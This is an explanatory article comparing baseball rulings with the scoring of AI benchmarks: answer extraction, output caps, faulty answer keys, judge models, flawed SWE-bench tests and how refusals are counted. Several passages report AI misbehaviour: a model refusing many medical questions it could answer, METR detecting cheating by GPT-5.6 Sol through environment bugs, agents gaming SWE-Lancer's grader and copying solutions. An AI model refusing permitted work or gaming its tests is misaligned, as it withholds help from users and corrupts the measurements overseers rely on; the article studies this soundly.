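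Players and managers may have argued less in 2026, the first season with challenges. Grab Some Pine's *Ejections fell in baseball's first challenge season, except in the Giants dugout* (2026) counted ejections in the league's box scores and found that they fell by 30%, from 173 in 2025 to 121 in 2026. Ejections by plate umpires fell from 139 to 60, as one would expect if challenges had replaced arguments about the strike zone, while ejections by base umpires rose from 34 to 61. But this is only one season's change, and ejections are a rough measure of arguing because most arguments end without one.

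Close Call Sports has slightly different totals, which suggest that arguing declined more among players than among managers. Its log for the 2025 regular season has 91 ejections of managers and 55 of players. By 25 September 2026, with a few days left in the season, it had 70 of managers and 28 of players. Players' ejections fell by about half and managers' by less than a quarter. That fits the design of the system, since players can challenge calls and managers cannot.

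Some of the remaining disputes are about calls that nobody can challenge. None of the last 17 ejections in the log up to that date was over a called ball or strike. Four were over checked swings, where a batter starts to swing and tries to stop. If the umpire decides that he swung, the pitch is a strike wherever it went. The season's first ejection came in Cincinnati in March, in a game where players challenged eight of the plate umpire's calls and won six (Front Office Sports, 2026). The umpire ejected Boston's manager, Alex Cora, and Close Call Sports attributes the ejection to a checked-swing call against a Boston batter.

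The challenge system also led to arguments about whether the umpire should have allowed a challenge. Umpires ejected at least five people, including Pederson, over refused requests during the summer. In another case, San Diego coach Steven Sousa argued about a pitch that was a strike, but Close Call Sports concluded that the umpire should still have allowed the challenge.

Checked swings may be next. The rulebook has no measurable definition of a swing, so testers in the Pacific Coast League, one level below the majors, had to supply one. Grab Some Pine explains that players there can have a bat-tracking system check whether the head of the bat went more than 45 degrees past the handle. Hitters benefited from the minor-league tests, according to The Canadian Press' *Could checked-swing reviews curb strikeouts?* (2026). A smaller angle would presumably have been better for pitchers. Whoever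 picks the angle therefore decides how hard it should be to strike a batter out, as well as how to settle disputed calls.

### George Brett's bat

A precise limit led to a famous baseball dispute over the purpose of a rule. On 24 July 1983, the Kansas City Royals were losing 4–3 to the Yankees in New York with two outs in the ninth inning when George Brett hit a two-run home run to put them ahead. The Yankees' manager, Billy Martin, complained that Brett had too much pine tar on his bat. Batters put this sticky substance on the handle for grip, and the rules allowed it no further than 18 inches from the handle end. The umpires laid the bat across home plate, which is 17 inches wide, and saw that the tar went well past the limit. They called Brett out, which ended the game as a 4–3 Yankees win.

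The umpires could argue from the text of the rules that a ball hit with a bat that broke the equipment rules was illegally batted, so the batter was out. But the pine tar rule had its own remedy, which was to remove the bat from the game.

The Royals protested to the American League, and its president, Lee MacPhail, restored the home run. He accepted that the umpires' reading was technically defensible but thought it went against the spirit of the rules. Pine tar does not make a ball go farther, and the limit was there mainly to keep balls clean. Two provisions in the rules led to different outcomes, so MacPhail could use the purpose of the limit to choose between them without overriding the text.

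The teams finished the game on 18 August, and the Royals won 5–4. Before the first pitch that day, Martin tried again to have the home run cancelled, this time claiming that Brett had failed to touch a base. The league had expected this, and the new umpires had a signed statement from the original crew that Brett had touched them all. MLB has since abolished protests, so a team could no longer win back a home run by protesting.

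The rules now cover a case like Brett's. Under the version of Rule 3.02(c) that Baseball Canada reprints, an umpire who discovers excess pine tar on a bat during or after a play may not call the batter out or eject him for it. If nobody objects before the batter uses the bat, the play stands. A batter in Brett's position would keep his home run but have to use another bat until he had cleaned off the excess.

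## Which edge cases arise when an AI answer is scored?

Short AI answers, such as a letter, a number or a name, are the easiest to score. A program extracts the answer from the model's output, normalises it (for example, by removing a dollar sign), compares it with the answer key and adds the result to the total. Each step has edge cases, and some outputs are incomplete when the program receives them.

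### Empty and unfinished outputs

Epoch AI compared providers, the companies that host open models, and found that every model's score on GPQA-Diamond varied with the provider. Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Others returned empty or incomplete outputs. A few requests hit the ten-minute timeout, and occasionally a model repeated the same passage until it reached the length limit. Providers also did noticeably worse with newer models, such as GLM-4.6, than with established ones, such as Qwen3.

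Evaluators and providers both cap the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may produce, and a model that reaches the cap stops even if its answer is unfinished. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run on GPQA-Diamond, so Epoch AI left out providers with lower caps.

To measure how much a cap can matter, Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave the model Qwen3-8B the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths, changing only the cap.

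| Cap (tokens) | Outputs cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

In a separate comparison, raising the output cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed only seven final answers and corrected none of them. The exact cap therefore hardly matters once nearly all outputs can finish, but if many were cut off, a low score is weak evidence that a model is bad at maths.

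A cut-off output can also contain something that looks like an answer. With reasoning mode on and a 256-token cap, Qwen3-8B used all its tokens on reasoning and never reached a final answer, yet it scored 8.4%. The scoring program presumably picked up numbers in the unfinished reasoning that happened to match the answer key.

An empty output may result from a provider error, a low cap on output length, or a refusal. It looks the same in each case, so the evaluator needs a record of why the output ended. Umpires have a similar problem when a ball hits the camera on the backstop, because the ruling depends on whether the ball was batted or thrown.

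### Finding the answer

Verma also saved one set of Qwen3-8B's outputs on GSM8K and scored it with three extraction rules. Taking the last number gave 90.37% accuracy. Taking the number after a marker of four hash signs gave 87.87%, because some outputs had their final value somewhere else. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or for a closing equals sign, gave only 54.59%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working. The first rule gave 472 more correct answers than the third on the same outputs.

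The last-number rule did best on these outputs, but it can fail too. The Stanford study *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) found that the last number in an output sometimes just repeats a condition from the question.

Multiple-choice questions ought to be easier to score, since the answer is a single letter. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The researchers gave each model 50 questions with four kinds of prompt, producing 1,000 outputs in total. Four people recorded which letter each output gave as its final answer, or marked it as having no valid answer. The researchers compared these labels with the results of a program that tried 18 search patterns in turn and kept the first match.

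On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the program's agreement with people was 97.9 when the prompt asked only for an answer in a fixed format, 90.7 when it left the format open, and 84.3 when it asked for reasoning first. People agreed with one another at 98.5 overall, so a human reader could usually tell what the model had answered.

Requiring a fixed format, such as a single letter, makes answer extraction more reliable, but it can also lower a model's score below what it could otherwise achieve. On science and maths questions, the models scored about five percentage points higher when they could answer freely, probably because they had room to work the problem out, though the format made little difference on humanities questions.

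To compare formats, Molfese and colleagues used xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers. It matched human judgments more often than the search patterns did, but it had trouble with outputs that contained two answers. One model's reasoning was that most Venus figurines come from Europe, but its output ended with "Answer: B. Africa". The human annotators marked such contradictory outputs as invalid. In a test set built from these outputs, xFinder flagged only 1.3% of those whose reasoning contradicted the final answer and 3.3% of those whose reasoning supported several answers.

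A model can also give the letter of one option and the text of another. If Paris is option C and the model answers "A. Paris", a program that checks the letter marks it wrong, while one that checks the word marks it right. The annotators' guidelines classed such answers as invalid too.

Some evaluators skip extraction and check which letter has the highest probability of being the model's next token. This works only if the model is about to give a letter. Verma scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. The model got 77.20% when it wrote out its answers. It got 21.10%, below the about 25% expected from guessing, when the program checked the probabilities at a point where the model was not reliably about to answer.

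Extraction failure rates also vary widely between models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a pattern search on the benchmark MMLU-Pro found no answer in 47.4% of outputs from a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, but in only 1.3% from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model. Larger models do not always have lower failure rates. On GPQA, the search failed on 21.2% of outputs from the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model and 4.9% from the 8-billion-parameter one.

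A scoring program can create a false result when it fails to find an answer. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) compared models' ordinary outputs with compressed ones and counted an answer as wrong if the program could not find it. Some models scored higher when they wrote less, partly because the program found more of their answers. On science and maths questions from MMLU, it found an answer in 49% to 85% of those models' ordinary outputs and in 81% to 97% of their compressed ones. The study therefore does not report a gain in accuracy where the program found fewer than 95% of the ordinary answers.

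### "$4.00" against "4"

After extracting an answer, the program has to ignore differences in form that don't matter. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, the correct answer is "$4.00" but the grader accepts only "4". Truong and colleagues found a real case in GSM8K, where the grader accepted $7 and rejected $7.00, even though the question gave prices to two decimal places. The grader also failed to match "3 PM" with "15:00".

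Mathematical notation offers many more ways to write the same thing. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that differ from the key only by a space, as in "2x" and "2 x", or by a plus sign in front of infinity. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) ran four automatic checkers on about 31,000 pairs of equivalent expressions, all of which a perfect checker would accept. Two of the checkers used the same software library with different settings, yet disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs.

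*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of research on such programs, reports that the four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. Checkers do better on ordinary maths outputs. They accept 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, and at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. So when strict matching errs, it is mostly by rejecting correct answers. There are exceptions; for example, one checker accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the number in the key is 10,000 or more, presumably because it allows a small relative error.

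A looser rule is not always better, because the answer's form may be part of the task. "4" is a good answer to a question about a price, but a poor one if the question asked for two decimal places.

### Ambiguous questions and wrong keys

An answer can also fail to match because the benchmark is wrong. Truong and colleagues looked for faulty questions in nine benchmarks by checking which models had answered which questions correctly. If a benchmark measures a single ability, a model that does well overall should be more likely to get any particular question right. A question is suspicious if strong models tend to miss it while weak ones tend to get it right.

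The researchers selected the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark and had them reviewed, mostly by people with relevant expertise. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the 50 had a real flaw. The flaw rate across a whole benchmark would be much lower, since the reviewers saw only the most suspicious questions. Some questions in MMLU asked for the "second most common" of something without giving a place or year. In a Thai exam, scanning software had apparently misread the numeral seven as three, which removed the correct answer from the options.

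Truong and colleagues also checked the first 100 questions of GSM8K and judged about 30 invalid. By their percentages, about 28 of these had grading problems like the one with $7.00, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong answer key. Most of the faults were therefore in the grader used by HELM, the public leaderboard that supplied the outputs, and a better grader could have made those questions usable.

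A few bad questions can change a ranking when the models are close together. An earlier review found that about 5% of GSM8K's questions were invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last before the benchmark was revised and second afterwards. But benchmark makers rarely revise their questions. In Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, says benchmark makers had a "mixed" reaction to the work, and that most agree better measurement is necessary but are often reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

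Revising a benchmark can introduce new faults. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used judge models to look for flaws in 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and in revised versions of some of them. One revised version, MMLU-Pro, is a harder form of MMLU with extra wrong options written by language models. The judges flagged a supposedly wrong option as correct in 10% of MMLU questions and 22% of MMLU-Pro questions. In one question about how much an element's atomic number changes, the keyed answer is "zero", but the new options include "does not change". The percentages are estimates, because the judges agreed only moderately with human reviewers.

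Evaluators can also correct an answer key after seeing the outputs, provided they treat all models alike. *The Shared Word* (2026) tests models on Dutch puzzles in which one word has to fit three clues. While reviewing answers marked wrong for some of the models, the researchers found words that fitted all three clues but were missing from the key. Checking only those models would have been unfair to the rest, so they reviewed every other answer that appeared at least six times across the experiments, added the valid ones to the key and rescored everything. A correct answer that only one or two unreviewed models gave could still count as wrong.

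### Wrong key or wrong judge?

On harder maths problems, a judge model often decides whether an answer is equivalent to the key. A correct answer may then be marked wrong because of an error in the dataset or by the judge. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two sources of error in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*.

A mathematician first went through all 4,428 problems in Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level maths, and edited 647 of them (14.6%). The mathematician also tagged 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for this kind of scoring, including 115 that asked for a proof, 61 that involved an image and 54 that asked for an estimate.

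Five models then answered the remaining 4,181 problems, and two judges, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, scored the same answers. Gemini 3 Pro came first with GPT-5 mini as the judge, but not with Omni-Judge. The judges differed most on the hardest problems, where their scores for one model were 12 percentage points apart.

The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these. In 14 cases the problem was in the dataset, usually a wrong or incomplete answer key. Leaving those aside, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements, mainly because it misjudged whether two answers were equivalent. In one case it rejected a fraction that only needed simplifying. The sample covers only disagreements, so 96.4% is not Omni-Judge's overall error rate, and mistakes that both judges made would not appear in it.

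One of the 14 dataset errors shows how the two kinds of fault can interact. The problem is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists four pairs, but 9 and 2 also work, because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a complete answer. GPT-5 mini, generally the better judge, marked it wrong because it followed its instruction to treat the key as correct. Omni-Judge marked it right, but for bad reasons.

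On 28 of the 61 tagged problems involving images, GPT-5 replied that it did not have enough information, which was true because the figure was missing. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. On one tagged estimation problem, GPT-5's estimate would have earned 18.44 out of 20 points under the contest's own rules, but it scored nothing because it did not match the exact value in the key.

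### Two hundred outputs, four scores

The evaluator has to decide how to count each output, even when everyone agrees about what is in it. Suppose that of a model's 200 outputs, 130 are correct and well formatted, 40 are wrong, 10 are correct but in the wrong format, 8 are refusals, 7 are timeouts and 5 are provider errors.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only correct, well-formatted answers count, out of all outputs | 130/200 | 65.0% |
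| Accept correct answers in the wrong format | 140/200 | 70.0% |
| Also drop timeouts and provider errors | 140/188 | 74.5% |
| Also drop refusals | 140/180 | 77.8% |

Each rule is unambiguous, and an evaluator could write any of them down in advance, but the highest and lowest scores are almost 13 percentage points apart. The choice of rule can also decide which model ranks higher. A second model with 145 correct, well-formatted answers and 55 wrong ones scores 72.5% under every rule. It ranks above the first model under the first two rules and below it under the last two.

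The timeouts and provider errors are missing data. The model's score should be 70.0% if it would have failed all 12 of those questions, and 76.0% (152/200) if it would have answered them all correctly. Dropping them gives 74.5%, which is a fair estimate if the faults occurred at random. That is plausible for provider errors, but timeouts are probably more common on hard questions, which take longer, so dropping them would inflate the score. It is better to run the failed requests again where possible.

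*Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) counted outputs with no extractable answer as wrong, then tried dropping them and giving them the score expected from guessing. The study tested eight models on 980 questions in six Indian languages and compared how much accuracy they lost in two language families, Dravidian and Indo-Aryan. When failed extractions counted as wrong, Aya-Vision-8B lost 13.2 percentage points more in the Dravidian languages. Failed extractions made up 54.3% of its Dravidian outputs, and about two-thirds of the gap depended on how the study scored them. Most models still did worse in the Dravidian languages under either of the other two rules, so the direction of the result was more reliable than its size.

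Refusals are harder to score because the model did respond. An evaluator can leave a refusal out of the total, as batting average leaves out walks, or count it as a failure.

*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts refusals, unreadable answers and missing outputs as wrong. This keeps the number of scored questions the same for every model and prevents a model from improving its score by avoiding difficult questions. If refusals did not count, the model in the example could raise its score from 77.8% to 100% by refusing the 40 questions it got wrong.

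A model may refuse questions it could easily answer. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with three other models, which refused at most 0.4% of the questions on text benchmarks. On the benchmarks where Fable 5 refused more than a negligible share, it ranked last of the four if refusals counted as wrong and first if they did not. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 missed, so difficulty does not explain most of its misses.

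Fable 5's lead is less certain than its fall to last place, because the study compared its accuracy on the questions it answered with the other models' accuracy on all the questions. On MedQA, Fable 5 scored 96.6% this way, against 96.0% for the next best model. Scoring all four models on only the questions Fable 5 answered would be a fairer test of its knowledge. A hospital choosing a model would still want to count the refusals, since each one would leave its doctors without an answer.

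## What happens when a precise scoring rule gives the wrong verdict?

If a model produces something evaluators can run or inspect, such as software or a changed database, a program can check it directly and return a pass or a fail, without searching the model's text for an answer. These checks are the closest thing in AI evaluation to the automatic double, because the trigger is observable and nobody chooses the outcome. They can still be wrong, and a program that scores an output incorrectly will usually repeat the error every time it checks that output.

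### How the tests work

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. The model gets the issue and the code from before the developers dealt with that issue, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. The evaluator applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The first group fails on the old code and should pass if the patch fixes the bug. The second passes on the old code and should still pass if the patch has broken nothing else. The model gets credit only if every test passes, so a patch that fails one test scores the same as a patch that fails them all.

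A typical test runs part of the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. People use judgement earlier, when they choose the inputs and expected values. In SWE-bench, the tests come from the developers' original fix, so whoever wrote them wanted to check that one solution and had no reason to allow for others.

To score an agent, the program can check a database, as in the flight-booking example. τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, compares the database at the end of each task with the state it should be in, regardless of the steps the agent took.

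### Guide dogs and bears

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's account of rules fits these checks well. He developed it in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) and summarised it in an article, *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991). He describes a rule as a generalisation that serves a purpose but fits it imperfectly, which leads to the over- and under-inclusiveness that Kaplow discusses. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it does not cover bears or pigs.

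A set of tests is in effect a rule that gives no credit to any patch that fails them, and its purpose is to exclude patches that don't solve the problem. In a false fail, the tests reject a patch that does solve the problem, much as a "no dogs" rule keeps out a guide dog. A false pass is a patch that gets credit without solving the problem, like a bear that the same rule would let in.

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The evaluator tests that the median of 3, 1 and 2 is 2, and that an empty list produces an error named ValueError. One model's function sorts the list and returns the middle item, or the upper of the two middle items if the length is even. It also produces ValueError for an empty list, so it passes both tests, but it returns 3 instead of 2.5 for 1, 2, 3 and 4. Another model's function is right for every list but names its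 error EmptyListError. It fails the second test even though the instructions never specified a name and it does everything they asked.

Schauer distinguishes two ways of treating a rule. Some decision-makers use it as a rule of thumb and depart from it when following it would defeat its purpose. Others follow it even when it gives the wrong result, and Schauer calls a rule treated this way entrenched. People often fall somewhere in between, like the league president who used a rule's purpose to settle the pine tar game. A testing program always follows the rule, because the tests are its only information about the rule's purpose.

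In a review of Schauer's book, Judith Wagner DeCew notes that he does not regard over- and under-inclusive rules as defective. A bad result raises the question of whether to keep or revise the rule. Evaluators have more reason to revise than baseball's rule-makers do, because every false fail or false pass makes the score less accurate.

### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because the tests rejected correct work. It had first audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required solutions to match details of how the original developer had written the fix. In another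 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One of these tasks is to change pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the original developer wrote but the task description doesn't mention. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name therefore fails with an import error. In another task, from the maths library SymPy, the developer had fixed three bugs at once. The description covers only one of them, so models often fixed that bug and failed the tests for the other two.

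Since the audit covered only tasks that were difficult for o3, the flaw rate for the whole benchmark is lower than 59.4%, unless the easier tasks are flawed just as often. But even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, the flawed ones would make up about 16% of the 500. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 95 tasks unsolved, so bad tests may explain a large share of those failures. These flaws remained even though OpenAI had created the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and filtering out those with similar faults.

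An over-strict test can reward a model for having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description does not explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release history. A model that didn't remember it could write an equally good patch and fail.

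OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Later in 2026 it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither group examined the tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher. These figures include tasks whose tests are too lenient as well as those whose tests are too strict. A separate audit of the full set, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable because they are ambiguous or their tests are too narrow.

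Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, checked verdicts instead of tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, it ran ten model configurations on 30 random tasks from each benchmark and had a judge model decide whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. Datacurve had an obvious interest in this result, and its judge model can make mistakes, but SWE-bench Pro's high rate of false fails is consistent with OpenAI's audit.

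Other benchmarks seem to do better. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), one agent plants a bug and writes a test for it, and another agent tries to repair the code. Two of the researchers examined 50 repairs that had failed only the test for the planted bug. They judged 45 to be real failures, three to be legitimate repairs and two to be ambiguous. That gives a false-fail share of 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1% to 16.2%. This isn't directly comparable to Datacurve's 24%, which is a share of correct patches rather than of failures. Two of the three legitimate repairs correctly rejected an invalid login token but used a different error name from the one the test expected, which makes them nearly identical to the median example.

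A false fail is hard for an evaluator to spot because it looks like an ordinary failure. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests whether agents can rebuild old software, reports 28 faults in its own checks. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. One task appeared to test whether an agent could solve partial differential equations. When the researchers changed only the name of one output field in a copy of a failed submission, the copy passed every check.

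### Wrong patches that pass

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares test results with the judgment of maintainers, who decide which changes their open-source projects accept. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025, covering 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch. After allowing for inconsistency among them, METR found that they would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

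METR made that allowance by mixing in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which turned a raw rate of 34% into 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models scored 24 percentage points higher with the tests than with the maintainers. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

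Some of the rejected patches were false passes that the tests should have caught, because they broke other code or failed to fix the bug. Others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Those should pass if the benchmark is meant to find out whether a model can fix a bug, but not if readers take the score as the share of a programmer's work that a model could do. The models had one attempt each, while a human developer normally gets to revise a patch after review. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

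Maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one issue. This result may differ from OpenAI's audit because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and those tasks are more likely to have bad tests. METR's sample is also small.

Checking the database can also produce false passes. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. In the tasks it passed, the customer wants something the airline does not allow, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, but so does never replying. An agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, passed only 35% of the airline tasks.

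To help developers catch such problems, Zhu and colleagues drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It has three parts:

- Task validity: an agent should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The do-nothing agent violates this.
- Outcome validity: a pass should mean that the agent completed the task. For a database check, the answer key should include every acceptable final state, and the program should also look for unwanted changes elsewhere.
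- Reporting: developers should publish known weaknesses and estimate how much they affect the scores.

The researchers applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. Most of the errors they measured inflated scores. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, varied the numbers in its test inputs but not their shape or layout in memory, and so overstated the rate of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. But in OSWorld, where agents operate a computer, websites had changed since the developers wrote the tasks. The changes broke 13 of the 46 problems in the section on the Chrome browser and lowered one agent's score there by 28 points. Ballpark rules also go out of date when a park changes, but the club makes those changes itself and so knows about them.

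### Passing by an unintended route

Sometimes a model passes an automated check by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the instructions forbid. An evaluator who notices can score the attempt in three ways.

When a model passes the checks by using a shortcut, counting the result as a pass follows the rule as written, and nobody has to decide which methods are legitimate. But the score then measures how well the model can satisfy the checks, which may differ greatly from how well it can do the work. Counting the result as a fail gives no credit for work the model did not do, though the model might have done the task properly if the shortcut had been closed. Baseball's three-base award for a thrown glove similarly applies whether or not the fielder could have reached the ball by running.

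Excluding an attempt that used a shortcut treats it as missing data. This can inflate the score, as dropping timeouts can, because a model has more use for a shortcut on a task it can't otherwise do. Exclusion also means that each model is scored on a different set of tasks. An evaluator avoids this second problem by dropping the same tasks for every model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, for example, uses only the 484 tasks that work on Epoch's own systems.

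In June 2026, METR (2026) published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under all three choices. It reported the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to estimate this by fitting a curve that relates a model's chance of success to task length. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

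| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model and its outputs are the same. Results on long tasks mostly determine where a strong model's curve crosses 50%, and excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of those tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

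METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the environment and using strategies that the task disallows, and it does not require proof of intent. The umpires' question about Kevin Kiermaier's double was harder because the fielder's intent mattered. Evaluators using METR's definition still have to find possible cheating and decide whether it fits, and METR says its result depended heavily on both detection and scoring. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

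Where possible, it is better to prevent the shortcut than to score it. Zhu and colleagues found that agents could score 100% on a benchmark called SWE-Lancer without solving any tasks, because its developers had not fully separated the agents from the grading material. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which follows the checklist, keeps its working agent away from the final test data and has a separate agent compute the score. Another agent then inspects every run for attempts to game the evaluation, and the researchers checked its decisions against human judgement. If the fault is widespread, an evaluator may abandon the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied existing solutions.

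### Why keep strict checks?

Having experts grade each output could avoid some of these faults, because they can recognise a good patch with an unexpected function name. But METR's maintainers turned down almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had already accepted, so expert review also has a large error rate, or at least a lot of disagreement. It is slow and expensive too. OpenAI uses trained reviewers for GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, and describes the approach as resource-intensive, though increasingly necessary.

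A program can score thousands of patches cheaply and normally gives the same patch the same verdict each time. Exceptions include tests whose results vary with the operating system or Python version, but developers can look for those by running the tests repeatedly.

Tests are also open to inspection. Anyone who doubts the verdict on the pylint task can find the line that imports "get_annotation", compare it with the task description and see what went wrong. It would be much harder to show that a maintainer had been too strict about style. Once someone finds a faulty test, the developers can fix it and rescore the saved patches from every model. Zhu and colleagues made this kind of repair to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. One of its checks looked for a certain command in a log without confirming that the command had run. Correcting the faults reduced the overestimate of agents' performance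 by 33 percentage points.

Developers can find some faults before they trust any scores. The researchers who rebuilt old software solved each case themselves by following the specification, to see whether an agent could reach the required accuracy. They also compared programs that models had written separately. If several agreed with one another but not with the answer key, the researchers investigated the key.

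AI has made this work easier. In *TestJack* (2026), agents examine code that passed a benchmark, especially the parts that the tests never ran, and write new tests to expose errors. A second agent decides which new tests the task instructions justify. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) applied the idea to AtCoder, a programming-contest site. Its agents wrote tests from the problem statement and one correct solution, without seeing the programs under audit. The audit covered 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted, and the tests showed that some were wrong.

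Repairs have had mixed results, however. OpenAI's experts cleaned SWE-bench in 2024 but left at least 82 bad tasks, and SWE-bench Pro was supposed to improve on that version. Both benchmarks took their tests from real projects, whose developers didn't write them to grade other people's code. DeepSWE's developers wrote their checks by hand for the benchmark, and Epoch AI says these test what the code does instead of how the programmer wrote it. That probably explains some of DeepSWE's low error rates, even allowing for who measured them.

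Schauer's own case for rules is mainly about power. A police officer who may ticket only drivers above 55 miles per hour has less power than one told to "ensure safe driving". Similarly, an evaluator who must accept the test results cannot pass a favoured model's patch because it was nearly right. This matters when AI companies score their own models. If OpenAI had corrected GPT-5.2's false fails one at a time, each correction might have been reasonable, but the comparison with its competitors' models would have been unfair.

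## Do written rules make graders agree?

A test program can check a code patch, but nobody can write one that reliably grades an essay or a conversation with a customer. Evaluators give those outputs to people or judge models, usually with a rubric, and hope that clear wording will make the graders as predictable as a program. Clearer rules and tighter procedures often make graders more consistent, but whether they make the scores more accurate is less certain.

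### Consistent, unanimous or correct

An umpire who calls every low pitch a strike is consistent. If a second umpire has the same habit, the two also agree, and both are wrong about the same pitches. High consistency or agreement therefore doesn't show that the verdicts are right.

Judge models can be very consistent. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the same 30 answers five times, with 510 rubric items to judge each time. All five verdicts matched on 99.2% of the items.

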